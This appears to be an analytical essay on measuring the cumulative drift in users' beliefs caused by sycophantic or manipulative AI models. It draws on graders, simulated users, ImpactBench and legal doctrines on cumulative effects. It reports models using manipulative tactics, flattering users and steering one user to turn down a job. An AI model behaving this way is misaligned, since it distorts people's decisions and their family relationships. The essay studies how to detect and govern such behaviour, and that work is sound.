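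Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the shift itself. Four models read each conversation and the person's first rating, then estimated the second rating. The rank correlation between predicted and actual shifts, which measures how well the predictions ordered people by their shift, was between 0.36 and 0.44. Adding each person's age, personality and other details didn't consistently improve the predictions.

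Despite these correlations, the errors were large, typically 20 to 22 points. Since the actual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, a grader that ignored the conversation and predicted the average shift for everyone would have done almost as well. Some of the models' success may come from the first rating, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points.

Averaging over many conversations reduces random errors but leaves any consistent bias. On average, GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low and Llama 3.1 70B's were 2.8 points too high. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, a nudge of 0.02 standard deviations is half a point, less than half the size of either bias. Added up over fifty conversations, the biases would come to about −64 and +140 points on a 100-point scale.

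All four graders date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may predict better. But participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, so the study can't show whether any grader can predict lasting shifts.

Graders are also least reliable on subtle replies. DeepMind's grader correctly classified 95% of clear examples, both with and without manipulative tactics. On difficult cases, it agreed with human labels only 57% of the time. Experts and lay people also disagreed with one another on these cases. The mild leans in the sequence about the brother are probably closer to the difficult cases than to the clear ones.

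### Simulated users who know too much

Simulated users can distort a test by reacting differently from real people. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's opinion, and had language models write the user's next message. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

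The simulator's reactions depended more on whether the assistant was right than real users' reactions did. When the assistant endorsed an opinion that a grader judged incorrect, the simulated user objected 58% of the time and real users 12%. In one case, a person argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulated user, who was supposed to hold the same view, explained what was wrong with it.

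This could make a sycophantic assistant look safer than it is. A real user who hears that the brother probably lied may accept the claim and build on it in the next question. A simulated user who raises a sensible objection would interrupt the feedback loop the test is meant to detect.

Other simulators came closer to the real difference between challenges and endorsements. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, both more than double the rates of real users in the same conversations. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real replies didn't help, but telling it to use only knowledge the user had displayed, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, brought its difference close to that of real users. Huang used language models to label the reactions and collected no human labels for the study, so the exact rates are uncertain.

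Simulated users differ from people in other ways. In tests of assistants that carry out tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. In the DeepMind study, the share of manipulative replies roughly doubled with simulated users, reaching 64.5% when the model was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not. Evaluators should compare a simulator's reactions with those of real users in similar conversations before relying on it.

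### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) uses simulated users and an automated judge on a large scale. Its 809 metrics, drawn from 26 sources, each describe either a helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to examine their own reasoning, or a harmful one, such as discouraging contact with other people. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a teenager or an adult for up to six turns, with private instructions to provoke a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna then judges whether the behaviour occurred.

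Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the helpful behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 53.1% of the time. The models differed much more in avoiding harmful behaviours than in showing helpful ones, with avoidance rates ranging from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The models avoided excessive flattery in only 36.7% of conversations.

Judging whole conversations catches failures that a check of the last reply would miss. In one example, a user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help choosing between two jobs. The model began with a balanced framework, then told the frustrated user to turn down the offer, and returned to the trade-offs when challenged.

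On four metrics that several outside experts reviewed, the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed with the majority of the experts in 83.3% of cases. Luna was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second to GPT-5.6 Terra on both kinds of behaviour. Repeating the test with another company's model as judge would make the ranking more convincing.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that ImpactBench measures behavioural proxies, not effects on people, and that its conversations can't represent slow processes such as belief change or growing dependence. Its failure rates don't estimate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users are trying to provoke them. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on one behaviour per conversation, so six slightly one-sided replies would pass unless a metric covered that pattern. No metric adds up the slant across several weeks of conversations.

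### Rankings and reasons for a trial

A pre-release test can justify ranking models by the behaviour seen in their outputs. If two versions receive the same messages and the same grader scores both, many of the grader's errors will affect both equally and cancel out in the comparison. They won't cancel if the grader misreads one version's style more than the other's, so a second grader is a sensible check. Small differences in rank mean little. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked second at avoiding harmful behaviour when ImpactBench weighted every conversation equally, but fourth when it weighted every source benchmark equally. GPT-5.6 Terra came first and DeepSeek V4 Flash last under both weightings.

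A test can also justify a trial and help the developer design it. Suppose the current version of an assistant has an average total of +2 on the family quarrels and the new version has +6, with most of the increase appearing only when memory is on. The developer could then run a trial for several weeks before general release, with memory on, among people in a dispute with a relative.

Neither total estimates drift. A score of +6 doesn't measure how far each reply moves a person, how quickly the shift fades or what the person asks next. Even the direction could be wrong, since Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant mostly supported people's leanings but moved them the other way. The trial is still worth running when the score is low. When DeepMind's model argued about policy without instructions to manipulate, fewer than one reply in ten contained a manipulative tactic, but 46% of the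 people who had started on the other side changed their minds.

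## Judging the total and deciding who answers for it

A trial often compares a new version of an assistant with the previous one. If each version moves users' beliefs slightly further than the last, every comparison can look acceptable while the total shift becomes larger than the developer would have approved at the start. Other companies' products may add to the same total. Environmental lawyers have dealt with this problem for decades by judging an action together with others that add to the same harm, though US law has recently moved away from this approach.

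### What the 1978 rule required

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of a major decision, such as approving a railway, before making it. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, issued government-wide rules for these reports. Their definition of "cumulative impact" still appeared in the 2010 Code of Federal Regulations.

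To apply the definition, an agency had to estimate what its own decision would add (the increment), count the other past, present and foreseeable actions, and choose a baseline, the condition from which to measure the change. The definition doesn't mention a baseline, but the answer depends heavily on which one the agency chooses. Suppose nine factories each put a tonne of waste a year into a river, and a tenth applies to do the same. The change is one tonne a year if the agency measures from the river as it is today, but ten tonnes a year if it measures from a clean river.

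The Council on Environmental Quality later published a non-binding handbook, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*. To show how many parties can contribute to one harm, the handbook cites a report that decisions by more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. It also quotes William Odum, who called this kind of damage "the tyranny of small decisions".

NEPA requires only a report. An agency that finds a serious cumulative impact can still approve the project if it explains why the benefits are worth it.

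### How a moving baseline hides drift

Suppose a developer reviews its assistant every three months by asking the same users to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they blame a relative for a quarrel. The developer accepts any rise of up to five points since the last review. It also asks the same question of a comparison group of similar people who are in a quarrel but have no assistant.

| Review | Users' average | Change since last review | Change since start | Comparison group | Difference between groups |
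|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | – | – | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 43 | +3 | +3 | 41 | 2 |
| 2 | 46 | +3 | +6 | 41 | 5 |
| 3 | 49 | +3 | +9 | 42 | 7 |
| 4 | 52 | +3 | +12 | 43 | 9 |
| 5 | 55 | +3 | +15 | 43 | 12 |
| 6 | 58 | +3 | +18 | 44 | 14 |

The assistant passes every review, because the average never rises by more than three points at a time. Yet users finish 18 points above where they began. If the developer had capped the total rise since the start at ten points, the assistant would have failed the fourth review.

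The starting score is also an imperfect baseline. Blame rose by four points even in the comparison group, perhaps because some of the relatives behaved badly, so the assistant accounts for 14 of the 18 points. Measured against that group, its effect passes ten points at the fifth review rather than the fourth.

A developer can also reset the baseline by accident. If it replaces users who leave the panel and measures changes in the new users' beliefs from the day they join, it will miss any influence that an earlier version of its assistant or another company's assistant has already had on them.

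### The Seven County railway

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had produced an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. The Board noted in the report that the line could lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but didn't fully analyse the effects of either. A federal appeals court overturned the Board's approval, partly for that reason.

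All eight justices who took part sided with the railway, but they disagreed about why. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that NEPA covers the effects of the project itself, even distant ones such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. He wrote that NEPA doesn't require an agency to study a separate project, such as an oil well, that the first one makes more likely. The agency may not be responsible for a harm even if it can foresee it, particularly if it has no authority over the separate project. Kavanaugh added that courts must defer to any reasonable choice an agency makes about where to stop its analysis.

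Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two others, reasoned more narrowly that the Board had no legal power to reject the railway because of what other people would do with the oil, so it could not have acted on a fuller analysis. She didn't treat the harm as trivial. The Board had estimated that the extra oil could produce up to 0.1% of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, about as much as Sweden emits.

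### Arguments for and against a narrower review

Kavanaugh's main practical concern is delay. Almost any project leads to others, as when a new airport leads to a new highway. If courts can require agencies to analyze each one, opponents can hold up a project by naming another remote effect, and agencies will write ever longer reports to protect themselves. Construction of the Utah railway had still not begun more than three years after its approval, and opponents have also used NEPA against wind and solar farms. If AI developers had a similar duty, they might have to delay an update that makes an assistant less sycophantic while they study everything else its users read.

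Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that it is useful for an agency to disclose a harm it can't prevent, because the public and other officials may act on the information. Paterson cites a 1989 Supreme Court case in which the Forest Service had to discuss measures to reduce the harm from a ski resort, even though it had no authority to impose those measures. If each agency studies only what it regulates, the largest effect may be left out of every report.

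Paterson's main example is Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline to bring Canadian oil to the United States. Burning the fuel accounted for about 61% to 79% of the oil's life-cycle emissions. The State Department had to approve the border crossing but doesn't regulate how people use fuel, so under *Seven County* it could have left out most of those emissions.

The Court also accepted that effects such as future drilling were too speculative to analyse. Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court Part IV* (2024), written before the ruling, points out that a total can be easier to foresee than its parts. Somebody will almost certainly burn the oil that a new well produces, even if nobody can predict where. Similarly, a developer might be able to predict that a million one-sided replies will increase how much users blame their relatives on average, without knowing which users will break off contact.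 Uncertainty about individual users is therefore a poor reason not to estimate the total effect.

### The repeal of the government-wide rules

The Council first repealed its definition in its 2020 rules, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), which also excluded effects that an agency had no legal power to prevent. Under President Biden, the Council restored the definition in 2022 and kept it in a 2024 revision. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed the Council to issue binding rules. The Council removed all of its NEPA rules that April and made the removal final on 8 January 2026.

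The Council said in the Federal Register (2026) that it had no authority to keep binding rules without the 1977 order. It also said it had not reconsidered their substance, so the repeal isn't a finding that cumulative analysis is useless. Supporters told the Council that opponents of development had used NEPA to stall important projects, and that each agency could now adapt its procedures to its own work. Objectors predicted confusion, more lawsuits and less protection for the environment. The Council called these harms speculative and said it had no choice anyway.

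NEPA itself still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects. An agency may include cumulative effects in its report, but no government-wide definition now requires it to. Paterson notes that the Council, in its 2025 guidance, reminded agencies that the relevant part of the statute doesn't use the term "cumulative effects".

Paterson also reads *Seven County* as cutting back cumulative analysis itself, although the Court never said it was doing so. A July 2026 decision, *Save the Sound, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*, partly supports this reading. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit applied the old cumulative-effects rule because it was in force when the agency approved the project. But the court cited *Seven County* in refusing to make the agency study possible taxiway upgrades more than five years away.

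The case also shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Tweed New Haven Airport in Connecticut lost its only airline in 2021, and another, Avelo, soon began flying there. The airport later asked to lengthen its runway and build a new terminal. The FAA included Avelo's flights in its baseline and predicted that annual boardings would rise from about 350,000 in 2022 to more than 1.2 million in 2031, with or without the project. On the longer runway, a Boeing 737-800 could carry 189 passengers instead of 162, so it would need a seventh fewer full flights to carry the same number of people. The FAA concluded that the project would reduce most pollutants.

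Opponents argued that a better airport would attract more passengers, and that the FAA should have quantified the effects of Avelo's arrival. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments. If the forecast is right, the FAA's comparison isolates the runway's effect, but it doesn't measure how much more pollution nearby residents have than before Avelo came. A developer could mislead itself in the same way by finding that version seven of its assistant is less sycophantic than version six. That comparison is useful for deciding whether to release version seven, but it doesn't show how much the first six versions have changed users' beliefs.

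### Yahey and the sum of many permits

A Canadian court has gone further than requiring a report. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled on a claim by the Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in the north-east of the province. Their ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900, and the treaty promised that they could continue to hunt, fish and trap. It also allowed the government to take up land for purposes such as mining and logging, so a single well or logging road did not necessarily break the treaty. The First Nations complained that the Province had permitted so many of them that the promise had lost much of its value.

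In *B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty*, Terry, Fortier and colleagues (2021) describe the judgment as the first Canadian ruling that the cumulative effects of many policies and projects, rather than one specific project, had infringed treaty rights.

The Province argued that it had infringed the treaty rights only if no meaningful ability to use them remained. Justice Burke rejected this and asked whether development had significantly or meaningfully diminished that ability. The judge found that the Province had allowed cumulative impacts to "meaningfully diminish Blueberry's exercise of its treaty rights" (quoted in Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021, *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8*).

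The evidence included maps of industrial disturbance, wildlife studies and testimony from community members about how their use of the land had changed. About 85% of the area in the claim lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. Justice Burke concluded that the 38,000-square-kilometre territory no longer had enough suitable land for Blueberry to exercise its rights meaningfully, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights*. The baseline was the way of life the treaty had promised to protect, so the Province couldn't reset it with each new permit.

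The judge also found that the Province breached the treaty by allowing extensive development "without assessing the cumulative impacts" (West Coast Environmental Law, 2021). A party in the Province's position therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody measured the total.

As West Coast Environmental Law explains, the court barred the Province from authorising further activities that would breach the treaty, but delayed the ban for six months. It also ordered the two sides to negotiate enforceable ways to manage cumulative effects. Existing permits stayed in force. In January 2023, the two sides signed an agreement that limits how much new land oil and gas companies can disturb each year.

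The judge's test suggests another way to assess influence on beliefs. *Counting Straws* (Olszynski, 2023) quotes the finding that development had "significantly diminished the ability of Blueberry members to exercise their rights". The test concerns that ability, and the number of wells is only evidence of its loss. An evaluator could likewise study whether users can still reconsider a belief, as well as how far it has moved. For example, the evaluator could check whether users would read a message from the brother, or change their minds if he produced a receipt for the missing money. A user whose blame has risen by 18 points might do both, while another whose blame has risen by five might do neither.

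However, "meaningfully" is vague. An AI developer could not know in advance how much loss of openness a court would tolerate, and two judges might disagree about the same user. The Blueberry case also had a written promise that set the baseline and a single government that had authorised the development, and cases involving AI users usually lack both.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with AI influence directly. Article 5 bans certain manipulative systems, but only if all of these conditions hold:

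1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The Act's preamble, which guides how courts read the law, refers in Recital 29 to harms that "may be accumulated over time". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans also list cumulative effects among the factors for deciding whether a harm is significant. A company therefore can't escape the ban just because each reply does little damage. But accumulation helps a regulator establish only the fourth condition, and the other three must still be met.

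Ordinary sycophancy may not meet the first. A user can see that the assistant is agreeing, and the developer may not have intended it to agree so much. A regulator could still have a case, because the recital covers techniques that people aren't consciously aware of or can't resist, and the company need not have intended to cause significant harm. A developer that knew flattery was impairing users' decisions and kept it to hold their attention would probably have a weaker defence than one that had tried to remove it.

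The second and third conditions concern behaviour and decisions. If a user blames the brother 14 points more but treats him as before, the change in belief may not count, even if it lasts. Leaving him off a wedding guest list is a decision, but it is difficult to prove that the assistant caused it. Suppose a trial finds that 20% of users with a sycophantic assistant cut contact with a relative, compared with 15% of users with a neutral one. The sycophantic assistant would account for about a quarter of the cases in its group, but nobody could tell which ones. Article 5 covers effects on groups as well as individuals, so this kind of evidence might be enough.

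The recital mentions significant harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. Losing touch with a brother could damage someone's psychological health, but a regulator would need evidence that it had done so or was likely to.

Another ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. It might cover an app that exploits teenagers' inexperience to make them depend on it, but probably not an assistant that agrees too readily with an ordinary adult about a family quarrel. According to the recital, common and lawful commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves manipulative.

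Both bans concern the effects of "an AI system", so they are awkward to apply when several products contribute to a harm. Under the recital, intent also may not be inferred from a distortion caused by outside factors that the company could not control or reasonably foresee. A developer's argument that another company's feed is such a factor seems weak, because the developer can easily foresee that many of its users also use social media.

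### Two assistants and a feed

Suppose a user asks two companies' assistants about a quarrel with a brother and scrolls through a third company's feed. All three push the user to blame the brother more than the evidence warrants, and together they raise the user's blame by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose also that each contributes an equal dose and that the response follows the slow-starting curve used earlier, with a maximum effect of 20 points.

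Each product alone would then raise blame by only two points. Removing any one while the other two remain would lower it by nearly four points, because the curve is steeper at higher doses. If the limit is five points per product, all three pass on either measure, even though their combined effect is twice the limit.

The choice of measure also affects how much each company appears to contribute. If each of the three has an effect of two points, they add up to six and leave four of the ten points unexplained, while effects of nearly four points each add up to about 11.5, more than the total. The larger figure fits the 1978 rule better, because the rule is about what an action adds to other actions and real users have all three products.

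The table shows how each legal approach might apply to this user.

| Approach | Who measures the total | Baseline | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 US rule | Each company, before it releases a product | The user's belief without the products, if the company chooses that baseline | Nobody, once the companies have published their reports |
| *Yahey* | The body that permits all three products | The ability to reconsider that the user is entitled to keep | The same body, before it permits anything more |
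| AI Act, Article 5 | Nobody, since a regulator examines one system at a time | The decision the user would otherwise have made | The company whose system meets every condition |

Under the 1978 rule, the three companies would each report on the same total. They would probably reach different figures, because none of them can see the others' records. Under *Seven County*, each could limit its report to the effect of its own product, and nobody would have to add up the effects.

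But Sotomayor's reason for excusing the railway board doesn't excuse an AI developer. The Board couldn't have rejected the railway based on a study of drilling and refining, whereas a developer that learns its users already get one-sided posts from a feed can make its own assistant more balanced, even though it doesn't control the feed. It needs only a rough idea of how much influence in the same direction its users already receive, not a trace of every effect of the feed.

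*Yahey* fits best when one company owns all three products. That company approves each product and can combine the records, much as British Columbia issued the permits and could have mapped the wells and roads. The company would find it hard to justify letting separate teams for the assistant, the feed and the writing tool each check only their own share. When the products belong to different companies, no existing body has the Province's role, since nobody licenses individual chat replies or feed rankings.

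Under the AI Act, a regulator might examine all three products and find that none causes significant harm by itself. The Act's reference to accumulated harm would help the regulator if one assistant had caused the damage over several months. It is less clear whether the regulator could hold one company responsible for harm that arose only from the three products combined.

### Measuring the total before dividing it

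In this example, the total effect is the easiest to measure. If blame has a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial that compares people who use all three products with people who use none needs about 100 people per group to detect the ten-point difference. Detecting what one product adds to the other two takes about 660 per group, and detecting the effect of one product used alone takes about 2,450. A regulator could therefore find out whether there is a problem well before it could tell how much each company contributed.

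An independent research group would be best placed to measure the total, because it could recruit people who agree to be given or denied all three products at random. The companies could fund the research and provide records with users' consent, but they shouldn't choose the baseline. The research group should compare people who have the products with people who don't, and keep the same comparison through every update. Where possible, it should recruit people at the start of a dispute, because removal tests can miss lasting influence. Publishing the total once or twice a year, rather than before every update, would avoid much of the delay that worried the Supreme Court.

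Before anyone has to act, the researchers would also need to show that the rise came from the products' slant and not from better information. Suppose they do, and a regulator decides that the total must fall from ten points to five. Removing one assistant's influence entirely would still leave a total of about six. If all three companies made equal percentage cuts, each would have to reduce its product's dose by about 42%. If the feed's owner refused, the dose from each of the two assistants would have to fall by about 63%.

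Equal cuts may not be fair or sensible. One assistant might be able to drop unearned praise without making its answers less useful, while the feed might have to hide posts that users want to see. The regulator could ask for larger cuts where users would lose least, or apply a general safety factor, like the one proposed for chemicals in Europe, which wouldn't require any company to know what the others are doing. Without such a rule, each company has a reason to wait, since the other two could bring the total down to five without its help.
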